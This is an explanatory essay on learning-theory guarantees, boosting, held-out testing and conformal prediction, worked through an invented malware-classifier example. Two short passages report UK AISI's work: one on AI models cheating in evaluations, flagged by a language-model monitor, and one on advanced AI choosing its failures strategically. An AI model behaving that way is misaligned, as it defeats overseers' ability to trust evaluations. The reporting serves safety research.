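# Inspection and learning-theory guarantees as grounds for relying on machine-learning methods

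## Opaque methods, ad-hoc techniques and what a learning guarantee says

Machine learning is the practice of building a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Its most common product is a classifier, a program that assigns an item one of a few fixed labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. To build one, engineers collect items whose correct labels they already know, then run a training procedure that searches a large set of candidate rules for one that agrees with those labels. The chosen rule's training error is the share of these training examples it still gets wrong.

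A low training error proves little about how a model will do on new examples. MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*, a commentary on the work of the computer scientist who founded the mathematical theory of learning, gives the extreme case of a filter that counts as spam only the exact emails labelled "spam" in its training set. The filter makes no training errors but catches no new spam. Users care about the true error, which is the probability that the model errs on a new example from the same source as the data. This can't be measured directly because it concerns examples that have not arrived yet. Engineers usually rely on held-out data instead. They set aside some labelled examples, keep them out of training, and count the finished model's mistakes on them.

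Many methods came into wide use because of such counts. An ad-hoc technique is a method that people use because it works in trials, without a theory of when it will work. Boosting builds an accurate classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones, each trained to correct those before it. It spread largely because it scored well, especially as the algorithm AdaBoost. Fox and Das, writing in 2000 about AI in medicine and other risky settings, complained that software design was often ad hoc and that AI design was little better. They wanted designers to ask of their systems, "do they work for good reasons?" *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes the remark in a footnote. It is an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

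Someone deciding whether to rely on a learned system, say to guard a hospital's computers, might trust it because it tested well, because a theorem limits its error, or because a person has read it and seen why it works. Testing is usually the easiest of these and applies to anything with inputs and outputs, including an opaque model, one whose workings a person cannot follow by reading it. But testing can miss failures on inputs that nobody tried. According to a 2009 work by Nusser that MIRI quotes, safety engineers distrust opaque models even when their measured accuracy is high, because nobody can feasibly prove that such a model will do well on every possible combination of inputs.

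A theorem could cover inputs that nobody has tested. Fox pointed out in 1993 that many branches of engineering stopped relying purely on empirical testing once they had strong design theories, which let designers predict how something would fail before it was built. Inspection, the examination of a model's internals, is another alternative to relying on testing alone. It works best on transparent models, which a person can understand by reading them, but the most accurate methods are often the least transparent.

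### An invented file classifier

These grounds are easier to compare on a single system. Suppose a security company wants software that labels program files as malicious or harmless. The example and all its figures are invented.

The engineers describe each file by 100 features, which are measurements such as the file's size or the number of system functions it calls. For each feature they fix 256 thresholds before they look at any data. They then gather 20,000 files with known labels, train on 10,000 and hold out the other 10,000. Their classifier is a boosted vote of stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. Each stump looks at only one feature. For example, a stump might label a file malicious if it calls more than 40 system functions and harmless otherwise. Either side of a threshold can be the malicious one, so there are 100 × 256 × 2 = 51,200 stumps.

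Working systems are much like this but larger. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark for malware classifiers, trains a detector with 500 rounds of boosting, using decision trees with 64 end points each, where a stump has two. At a setting that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless files, the detector catches 94.48% of the malicious files in the test set. True error is always the error on a particular stream of files, because it combines the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed malware in proportions that depend on how many of the files are malicious. If half of all files were malicious, the detector would err on about 3.3% of them. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, it would err on about 1%, and nearly every error would be a false alarm.

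### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, described a possible guarantee for learned programs. He assumed that examples arrive at random, with frequencies the learner does not know. He asked for a procedure that, in a feasible number of steps and with high probability, returns a program that errs on only a small fraction of examples arriving with the same frequencies. The standard name for this is "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

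Two numbers define "probably approximately correct" precisely: an error level e and a failure probability d. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − d, training returns a classifier whose true error is at most e. "Approximately" refers to e and "probably" to d. Valiant used one parameter for both and remarked that two would be more precise; two are now standard.

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* why neither number can be zero. Some error has to be allowed because a learner might have to see every possible item to rule out every rare corner case. The training examples might also, by bad luck, be unrepresentative. The company's 10,000 training files could happen to include no ransomware, and then the training procedure would have no examples from which to learn to spot it.

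A confidence of 95% means that if a hundred companies each gathered their own files from the same source and trained in the same way, we should expect at most about five to end up with a classifier worse than e. It does not mean that the classifier is right about 95% of files. A company cannot tell from its training files alone whether its own classifier is worse than e.

Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds ten types of marble in unknown proportions, and someone wants a sample that includes every type except, perhaps, rare ones that together make up less than 1% of the urn. By his formula, 2,921 draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions are. This is attractive because nobody has to know how common each type of marble is or, by analogy, each type of malware.

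### The simplest case, worked through

Suppose that training picks a rule from a set H of candidates, fixed in advance, and that the rule makes no mistakes on n training examples. How large must n be for this to be good evidence that the rule will make few mistakes on new examples?

Consider first a single bad rule, one whose true error is above e. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − e, so it gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). That is the chance that this one bad rule looks perfect by luck. Training searches the whole of H, though, and any bad rule in it might be the lucky one. The chance that at least one of them looks perfect is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H| × exp(−en), where |H| is the number of rules in the set. Requiring this to be no larger than d and solving for n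 gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

With that many examples, and with confidence 1 − d, every rule in H that makes no training errors has true error at most e.

If the company uses a single stump rather than a vote of many, it has 51,200 candidates, and ln 51,200 is about 10.84. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing the sum of these by an error level of 1% gives about 1,384 examples. As a check, a stump that errs on 1% of files has less than a one-in-a-million chance of classifying 1,384 files without a mistake, and 51,200 such chances add up to a little under 5%.

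| Candidate rules | Error level e | Confidence | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One stump, chosen before seeing data | 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 51,200 stumps | 1% | 95% | 1,384 |
| 51,200 stumps | 1% | 99.9% | 1,776 |
| 51,200 stumps | 0.1% | 95% | 13,840 |
| All programs up to a million bits long | 1% | 95% | about 69 million |

Raising the confidence requires few extra examples, while lowering the error level requires many. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 51,200 stumps adds about 1,084 examples. A rich enough set of rules still requires impractically many, as the last row shows.

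The formula also gives a limit on true error for a given number of training files. If the stump makes no errors on the full set of 10,000 training files, its true error is at most 0.14%, with 95% confidence. A proved upper limit on true error that is computed from the training data and holds with a stated confidence is called a generalization bound. For the million-bit programs, the same 10,000 files give a bound of about 6,900%. This bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

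In practice no single stump would sort 10,000 real files without a mistake. A version of the theorem that allows training errors limits the gap between training error and true error. It requires many more examples because e is squared: n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / (2e²). For the 51,200 stumps, limiting the gap to one percentage point takes about 69,200 files. With 10,000 files, the gap could be as wide as 2.6 points.

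### What the theorem assumes

The set H has to be fixed before anyone looks at the training data. Suppose an engineer browses the training files, notices an odd string that separates the malicious ones from the rest, and adds it as a 101st feature. H must then include the stumps for every feature she might have added, not just the 512 for this one, because she would have noticed a different string in different files. Likewise, if the 256 thresholds are tuned to the sample, the count must include every value they could have taken.

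The other assumption is that the data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Independence justifies the multiplication in (1 − e)ⁿ. If the 10,000 files include hundreds of lightly edited copies of the same program, they provide less evidence than 10,000 separate files would. If the distribution is fixed, the training files are evidence about next month's files. Servedio illustrates a change of distribution with an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest.

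Malware fits neither half of this assumption well, because its writers deliberately change their files. Even if the bound on true error is correct and the classifier errs on only 0.14% of files, an attacker who finds one malicious file among those errors can send it ten thousand times. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the general point that safety arguments about average behaviour do not give high assurance when an attacker can force a model into its rare unsafe states. In a companion post on its plans for alignment research, UK AISI adds that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced AI model that chooses them strategically.

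### The assessment of 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave an influential answer to the question of how much such a theorem would help someone responsible for safety. The article, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, grew out of a conference that year on the future of AI and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures.

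"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses learning theory under the heading of verification, meaning methods that give high confidence that a system will satisfy stated formal constraints. Its benchmark is ordinary software such as seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that programmers mathematically checked against a formal specification. Such software is proved correct for a machine that its designers know completely, but an AI system works in surroundings that its designers know only in part. That is one reason to have the system learn, and learning makes verification harder. According to the paper, probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds exist mostly for "somewhat unrealistic settings", namely learning from labelled i.i.d. data and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with a single simple agent that can observe everything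 relevant. Even there, the bounds require "prohibitively large sample sizes to obtain meaningful guarantees".

The same judgement appears word for word in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compiled partly for people seeking its grants. The survey calls for research into methods for making strong statements about how learning algorithms perform. It also allows that software-engineering standards, rather than formal proof, might be the best way to gain high confidence in large AI systems.

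The complaint about sample size is fair for the models people want to use, even though any security company could gather 1,384 examples in an afternoon. A single stump is too crude to catch much malware, and a boosted vote or a neural network comes from a far richer set of rules, for which simple counting soon requires millions of examples. Better ways of measuring richness have since helped. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives informative bounds for language models that screen other models' outputs, even from small data sets, though it still relies on the i.i.d. assumption.

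The complaint about unrealistic settings is less dated, and more data would not resolve it. Russell and colleagues observed that a verification theorem always says that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour meets certain requirements. Relying on such a theorem can go wrong because the assumptions are false, as when malware writers change their methods, or because the requirement was the wrong one. For example, a true error below 1% is a poor requirement if the remaining errors include the one program that shuts down the hospital.

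It is still unclear whether anyone can use the company's 10,000 training files to compute a usefully low limit on the error of the boosted classifier it plans to sell, and whether that limit would hold for files that attackers wrote to defeat the classifier. If either answer is no, the company has to rely on its held-out files and on whatever a person can learn by reading the model.

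## How boosting works and why it was adopted on results alone

Boosting started as a question about probably approximately correct learning, which requires a strong learner, one that can reach any error level given enough examples. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered weak learners, whose classifiers need only be somewhat better than guessing, for example right 51% of the time. They asked whether every problem that has an efficient weak learner must also have an efficient strong one.

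There were reasons to doubt that a weak learner could always be made strong. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an efficient learner for certain classes of rule could also break well-known public-key cryptosystems, so some learning problems are probably infeasible however many examples there are. And the obvious way to strengthen a weak learner, running it many times and letting the resulting classifiers vote, doesn't work in general.

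*Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988), a class project paper, gave a small counterexample to boosting by majority vote over repeated runs. Its learner begins with a rule that is too strict, drops a condition whenever a positive example violates it, and stops as soon as the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. One rare type makes up 1% of the positives. At least 99% of runs stop with a condition that rejects this type, so a majority vote rejects it too, and more runs don't help. Kearns suspected that later classifiers should train on the mistakes of earlier ones. He listed three ways to do this and hoped either to discredit them or to prove one correct.

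Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak learners can always be made strong, using a related scheme with three classifiers. The first trains on ordinary examples. The second trains on a mixture in which the first is right exactly half the time, so the first's predictions are no help there. The third trains only on examples where the first two disagree. Their majority vote is the final prediction. If each classifier has error at most a on its own examples, the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³.

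For a = 40% this gives 35.2%, a modest gain. But the three-way vote can itself be one of the three classifiers in a larger vote, and so on. The limit then falls to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and, at the sixth level, 0.24%, where the vote contains up to 3⁶ = 729 weak classifiers.

The proof requires a weak learner that beats guessing on every mix of examples, because the scheme keeps changing the mix. Beating guessing on one mix is not always enough. Schapire notes that Kearns and Valiant had found a class of rules that can be learned weakly but not strongly when all inputs are equally likely. A security company could easily find stumps that get 60% of ordinary files right, but it could not check that some stump would still beat guessing on every mix of difficult ones.

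### AdaBoost, step by step

Boosting methods before AdaBoost required the user to know in advance how much better than guessing the weak learner would be. Freund and Schapire (1997) removed this practical defect in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. Their algorithm measures each classifier's error as it goes and adapts, which is why it is called "adaptive boosting", or AdaBoost.

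Write +1 for "malicious" and −1 for "harmless", and suppose there are n training files. AdaBoost works as follows.

1. Give every file the weight 1/n.
2. Ask the weak learner for a classifier hₜ that does well on the weighted files. The invented company would try all 51,200 stumps and keep the best.
3. Add up the weights of the files that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error, εₜ.
4. Give hₜ the vote weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
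5. Divide the weight of each wrongly classified file by 2εₜ and that of each correctly classified file by 2(1 − εₜ). Then return to step 2.

After T rounds, the finished classifier adds up α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x) for a new file x and answers "malicious" if the sum is positive. (Freund and Schapire's own vote weights are twice as large. The factor of ½ is common in later presentations, such as Belanich and Ortiz (2015), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, and makes no difference to who wins the vote.)

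If ten files each have weight 1/10 and the first stump misclassifies files 1, 2 and 3, its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. Each misclassified file then gets weight 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and each correctly classified file gets 0.1/1.4 = 1/14. The three misclassified files now hold half of the total weight. The first stump would therefore be exactly 50% accurate under the new weights, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

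Suppose boosting finds a stump that is right about files 1, 2 and 3 but wrong about 4, 5 and 6, and in the next round finds one that is wrong about 7, 8 and 9.

| Round | Files classified wrongly | Weighted error | Vote weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 3/14 = 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 3/22 = 0.14 | 0.92 |

Each stump misclassifies three of the ten files, but their weighted vote classifies all ten correctly. The vote is closest on files 7, 8 and 9, where the first two stumps outweigh the third by 1.07 to 0.92.

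### The training-error theorem

A classifier's edge is the amount by which it beats guessing, γₜ = ½ − εₜ. Freund and Schapire proved that the finished vote satisfies

training error ≤ exp(−2(γ₁² + γ₂² + … + γ_T²)).

To prove the formula above, we can ignore the rescaling that keeps the weights adding up to 1. Each round then multiplies a file's weight by exp(αₜ) if the classifier is wrong about it and by exp(−αₜ) if it is right. If the finished vote gets a file wrong, at least as much vote weight went against the correct label as for it, so the file's final weight is at least its starting weight of 1/n. Each round also multiplies the total weight of all files by 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)), which is below 1 unless the error is exactly one half. If the total has shrunk to 1% of its starting value, at most 1% of the files can still have their starting weight or more, so the vote is wrong about at most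 1% of them. The formula follows because each of these factors is at most exp(−2γₜ²).

If every stump has an edge of 0.1, meaning it is wrong on 40% of the files by weight, the limit for the company's 10,000 training files falls quickly.

| Rounds | Limit on training error | Training files wrong, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.5% | 1,353 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 300 | 0.25% | 24 |
| 400 | 0.034% | 3 |
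| 461 | 0.0099% | 0 |

After 461 rounds the limit drops below one file in 10,000. A classifier can't be wrong about a fraction of a file, so it must be right about all of them. The limit is often higher than the actual error. For the ten files above, it is 60% after three rounds, when the actual error is zero.

Unlike Schapire's 1990 proof, this theorem uses only the edges that the company observes during training, so it requires nothing of the weak learner on mixes of files that never come up. But the edges may not stay at 0.1. Freund and Schapire expected weak learners to do worse as the weights moved further from the original mix. Suppose one malicious file and one harmless file have identical values on all 100 features. No vote of stumps can be right about both, so the training error never reaches zero. By the theorem, the squared edges then can't add up to more than about 4.6, however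 long training goes on, so the edges must eventually shrink toward zero.

### Why this says nothing yet about new files

The theorem covers only the training files, and its proof does not depend on where their labels came from. Suppose someone labelled the 10,000 files by tossing a coin. The best of the 51,200 stumps would probably match the coin tosses on about 52% of these files by chance. If boosting kept finding a stump with an edge of 0.02 in every round, 11,513 rounds would be enough to fit every coin toss. The theorem would still hold, but the classifier would misclassify about half of all new files.

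Freund and Schapire, who invented AdaBoost, proposed controlling error on new examples by keeping the weak classifiers simple and limiting the number of rounds. In the paper that proved AdaBoost's main theorem, they gave a bound on this error that grows looser as rounds are added, but warned that such bounds might be well above the real error and lead users to stop training too soon. As a simpler alternative to using the bound, they suggested setting some examples aside and choosing the number of rounds that gives the fewest mistakes on them.

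### How it spread

There was always some reason to expect boosting to work, so it was never ad hoc in that sense. But users adopted it without a theory for predicting how well it would do on new data.

By 1997 Freund and Schapire could already cite successful experiments by themselves and six other researchers. On many problems, error on new data kept falling, or at least did not rise, through hundreds of rounds, though the bounds of the time gave no reason to expect this. In 2003 the two won the Gödel Prize, an award for theoretical computer science. Belanich and Ortiz quote the citation, which praises AdaBoost for reducing errors on benchmarks "even while its theoretical assumptions are not known to hold".

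The statistician Leo Breiman called AdaBoost the best off-the-shelf classifier for a wide variety of data sets, but it also bothered him. In a 2002 lecture, which Belanich and Ortiz reproduce in part, he said that for five years he had called understanding AdaBoost the most important open problem in machine learning. He had proved that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible error with unlimited data, but an essential step of the proof failed for any finite data set.

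More rounds of boosting also sometimes made results worse. When Belanich and Ortiz boosted stumps for 20,000 rounds on a heart disease data set, the test error appeared to rise for about the first 5,000 rounds before levelling off. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (Martinez and Gray, 2019) cites several studies in which boosting did worse with more rounds, especially on noisy data. Step 5 suggests one likely reason. With a weighted error of 0.4, each mistake on a file multiplies its weight by 1.25, so a mislabelled file whose label ten stumps in a row fail to match ends up with more than nine times its original weight. AdaBoost then gives priority to fitting an incorrect label. This is a concern for malware, where labels often come from other antivirus products that disagree.

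### Gradient boosting and XGBoost

Most people who use boosting today use gradient boosting, which the statistician Jerome Friedman developed around 2000, rather than AdaBoost. Gradient boosting grew out of the observation that each round of AdaBoost is a step towards minimising the average of a penalty, exp(−yF(x)), where y is the correct label and F(x) is the weighted sum of votes. It can minimise other penalties step by step in the same way.

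In the usual version for two labels, the model keeps a running score for each file and converts it to a probability p that the file is malicious. In each round it computes a residual for each file, which is the true label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus p. A malicious file with p = 0.8 has a residual of 0.2, while a harmless file with the same p has a residual of −0.8. The next decision tree learns to predict these residuals, and the model adds a fraction of the tree's output, often a tenth or less, to the running scores. A residual never exceeds 1 in size, whereas an AdaBoost weight (before rescaling) can grow without limit, so a mislabelled file distorts the model less than it would in AdaBoost.

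XGBoost, which Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin described in 2016, is a fast implementation of boosting with several additions. It uses the curvature of the penalty as well as its slope, adds a further penalty for trees with many end points or large outputs, and can train each tree on a random selection of files and features. It became famous through Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions for examples whose labels the organisers keep hidden. Chen and Guestrin reported that 17 of the 29 winning entries described on Kaggle's blog in 2015 used XGBoost. A few years later, Martinez and Gray wrote that ensembles, the wider family of methods that combine many classifiers, had won most of the top machine-learning competitions.

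A competition of this kind scores entries only on their accuracy on hidden data from the same source, so a proof earns no points. It's therefore unsurprising that the winning versions of boosting came to differ from the one in the theorem.

Some of the differences are harmless. Freund and Schapire's proof works for any vote weight, but shrinking the votes increases the number of rounds needed. If the invented company shrank each AdaBoost vote to a tenth of its size, it would need about 2,400 rounds instead of 461 to be sure of zero training error. Other differences matter more. Gradient-boosted trees output numbers fitted to a different penalty, so the formula with squared edges does not apply to them without changes. Users typically stop training when validation error stops falling, and they try many settings for tree depth, step size and penalties. Common implementations also choose their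 thresholds from the training data, so if the company switched to a standard package, the count of 51,200 stumps would no longer apply, though its classifier might well improve.

### Boosted trees in 2025

For about a decade, boosted trees were the default for tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the company's files and features), even as neural networks took over images and text. The trees' lead has since narrowed. TabPFN, a neural network that Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in January 2025, is trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels directly. It was more accurate than tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

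Results were more mixed on TabArena, a continually updated benchmark from the same year. Boosted trees still performed strongly, but models like TabPFN did best on the smaller data sets, and other neural networks matched boosted trees when given enough computing time. By November 2025 a successor, TabPFN-2.5, led TabArena and could handle tables of up to 50,000 rows.

The company's 10,000 training files with 100 features are well within that range, so on accuracy alone it would now have good reason to try TabPFN first. Real malware collections are often far larger. EMBER2024, for example, contains millions of files. The case for TabPFN also rests mainly on benchmark scores, so switching would replace one method adopted on results with another. The company would also find a large neural network harder to read than a stump.

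### Is it a problem to adopt methods this way?

Breiman gave the best-known defence of judging methods by results. His 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics described one culture that assumes a particular random process produced the data, fits a model of it and draws conclusions from that model. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for whatever predicts well on new data. Breiman thought that most statisticians belonged to the first culture and that this had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. If the assumed process is wrong, we learn little about the world from theorems about the model, whereas measuring predictive accuracy at least tests a method against real data.

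He still saw a need for theory. In the 2002 lecture he said he was no fan of "endless asymptotics", but he had been pressing his colleagues in theory for years to settle whether AdaBoost approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows.

The same issue came up in a 2013 conversation about research strategy (transcript in MIRI, 2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that AI developers first look for effective algorithms and only then try to interpret them. If the internals are hard to make transparent, he said, people give up and use the algorithm anyway. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed. He said people usually begin with some theoretical justification, try the method, and develop more theory for the methods that work, so that theory and practice are "interleaved". Yudkowsky replied that having a theoretical justification is different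 from having transparent internals. He gave boosting as an example, because anyone can read a single decision tree, but boosted trees are harder to read and need special tools. Steinhardt doubted that boosting made much difference, since even a single tree can split the data in ways that are difficult to interpret.

The history of AdaBoost fits Steinhardt's description better. A theoretical question led to an algorithm, and its success led to a long search for explanations. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, because the training-error theorem justifies the procedure, but understanding its proof doesn't tell anyone why a vote of 461 stumps classified a particular file as malicious.

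The argument became a public quarrel in December 2017. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemy had worked, producing real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought such methods were fine for photo-sharing services, but he objected to them in systems that affect health care or public debate, which he wanted to rest on verifiable knowledge. He asked researchers for more simple experiments and simple theorems to explain why their methods work.

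Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that he fundamentally disagreed. He argued that useful devices have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He saw nothing shameful in using a method that theory could not yet explain, and thought that refusing to do so did harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade, partly because the theory was lacking, despite good evidence that they worked.

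LeCun is persuasive about how research should proceed. If people had waited for a satisfactory explanation of AdaBoost, they would have gone without one of the most accurate classifiers of its time, and researchers would have had fewer results to explain. But Rahimi's complaint was largely about where people use such methods, and the precedents don't resolve it. Steam engines ran for more than a century before thermodynamics, and some of their boilers exploded in that time. A hospital choosing a malware filter faces a similar risk, because it will be harmed if the filter fails. It can reasonably buy a classifier that no theory fully explains, but it needs some other reason to expect few errors on its own files. The first evidence a vendor will offer is the error rate on files that it kept out of training.

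## Testing the system on data it was not trained on

The invented company ran its finished classifier, a boosted vote of stumps, on the 10,000 files it had held out and counted 200 errors, a measured error rate of 2%. A hospital that wants to know whether the filter is safe can't use this figure until somebody restates the question as one that can be answered by counting errors.

### From a safety claim to a testable one

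A testable claim specifies a failure, a rate, a population and a level of confidence. The company might claim, with 95% confidence, that its classifier mislabels at most 3% of the files its customers receive.

Testers have to define carefully what counts as a failure. Missed malware and false alarms cause different harms, so a hospital would want a separate limit on each. Someone also has to decide, case by case, whether a failure happened. When the UK's AISI measured how often AI models cheat in its evaluations, it defined cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model then read the record of each run and flagged violations. This monitor may miss some, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The company has a similar problem if its labels come from other antivirus products. If they all miss a virus, it is labelled "harmless",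 and the classifier is marked correct when it misses the virus too.

The right unit for the rate depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure on demand for one that acts only in an emergency, like a reactor's shutdown system. A malware filter is more like the shutdown system, because the chance that it misses a given malicious file matters most. If it misses 3% of malicious files, a hospital that receives 200 of them a year should expect about six to get through.

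Held-out files are evidence only about the source they came from, so testing a system on 10,000 files from a public malware collection can't establish a limit on its error rate for a hospital's email attachments. The test also can't account for distribution shift, a later change in the kinds of files the system receives.

### A bound that does not depend on the training method

Training ended before anyone used the held-out files, so the classifier was already fixed when it met them. If the files are independent draws from the right population, each one is a trial with the same unknown chance of error, like a toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading such a count can be. The chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of held-out files. Setting this equal to d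 and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/d) / (2n)).

For 10,000 files and 95% confidence, t is 1.2 percentage points. The true error is therefore at most 3.2%.

This is the earlier formula for rules that make some training errors, with the number of candidate rules set to one. The number is one, however many rules the training procedure searched, because the search did not use the held-out files. Choosing one of 51,200 stumps using the training files left a possible gap of 2.6 points, and a vote of many stumps is chosen from a far larger set.

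The argument does not depend on boosting. If the company had used XGBoost, a neural network or an engineer's hunch, 200 errors in 10,000 files would give the same limit. A method can therefore be entirely ad hoc and still produce a classifier with a proved limit on its error. The proof covers only that classifier, so the company needs a new test if it retrains.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher limit than necessary because it has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where counts vary the most. An exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. The exact limit is the largest true error rate at which there is still a 5% chance of 200 or fewer errors, which is about 2.25%.

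Suppose half of the held-out files are malicious and 150 of the 200 errors are missed malware. The company can then state separate limits on the rate of missed malware and the rate of false alarms.

| Result on held-out files | Measured rate | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 errors in 10,000 files | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.25% |
| 150 misses in 5,000 malicious files | 3.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
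| 50 false alarms in 5,000 harmless files | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| No errors in 10,000 files (for comparison) | 0% | 1.2% | 0.03% |

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90% confident that the limits on misses and false alarms both hold.

### Conformal prediction

A limit on the error rate doesn't identify which files the hospital should worry about. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to help with this. It replaces any model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction.

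1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model does badly on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new example, output every label whose score would be at most q.

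Suppose nine calibration files have scores 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the output includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives a new file a 97% probability of being malicious, the output is "malicious". If it gives 55%, the output is both labels, which means "don't know", and an analyst can look at the file.

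The proof starts by ranking the new file's score, computed with its correct label, alongside the nine calibration scores. If all ten files come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places, even if the model is poor. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it can't exceed q and the output includes the correct label.

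Suppose the company calibrates on 10,000 files with α at 0.5%, but its "model" picks a random probability for each file. The output will still contain the correct label for at least 99.5% of new files, because about 99% of them will get both labels. With the real classifier, the share of files that get both labels should be far smaller, and the company can measure it. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise note that the guarantee always holds but its usefulness depends on the score.

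The guarantee is also an average over all files. If only 1% of incoming files are malicious, the output could leave out the correct label for half of them and still include it for 99.5% of files overall. Calibrating separately on malicious and harmless files fixes this problem but requires enough of each. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With nine files, an unlucky set can push the real rate far below 80%, while with 10,000 the rate would rarely miss a 99.5% target by more than about 0.2 points.

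### Choosing among many models with one test set

Suppose that, instead of testing one classifier once, the company trained 1,000 versions, tested them all on the same 10,000 files, and chose the one with the fewest errors, 200. If every version had a true error rate of 2.5% and their mistakes were unrelated, the best result would probably be about 200 errors. The company would then report an upper limit of 2.25% on the error rate of a classifier whose true rate is 2.5%.

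If the company fixed all 1,000 versions before it saw any test results, the correction for testing many versions is small. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, starts from this case. As with the 51,200 stumps, the chances of a misleading count for each version add up, so for k versions the formula uses ln(k/d) in place of ln(1/d). For 1,000 versions, this widens the Hoeffding allowance from 1.2 to 2.2 points and raises the exact limit from 2.25% to about 2.6%. A million versions would widen the Hoeffding allowance only to 2.9 points.

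But the correction fails when developers look at one score before they design the next version, as they usually do. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On the company's files, the attacker would submit 1,000 lists of random labels for the 10,000 held-out files and see the score of each. By luck, about half of the lists would match more than half of the correct labels. The attacker would keep these and submit their majority vote. Each list is slightly better than chance on these particular files, and the vote combines these small advantages, much as boosting does. The vote would get only about 43% of the held-out files wrong, yet on new files it would do no better than chance. That gap is 7 points, while the allowance for 1,001 fixed models is 2.2. The allowance doesn't apply because the final list depended on the earlier scores, so it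 could have been any of an enormous number of lists.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard like Kaggle's, with 4,000 labels behind the public score, and found the score strongly biased. They proposed the Ladder, which releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This hides the small fluctuations that a participant could exploit, and the best score can improve by the full margin only a limited number of times. The number of possible histories of released scores is therefore small enough for the correction for k models to cover every model that any of them could lead to.

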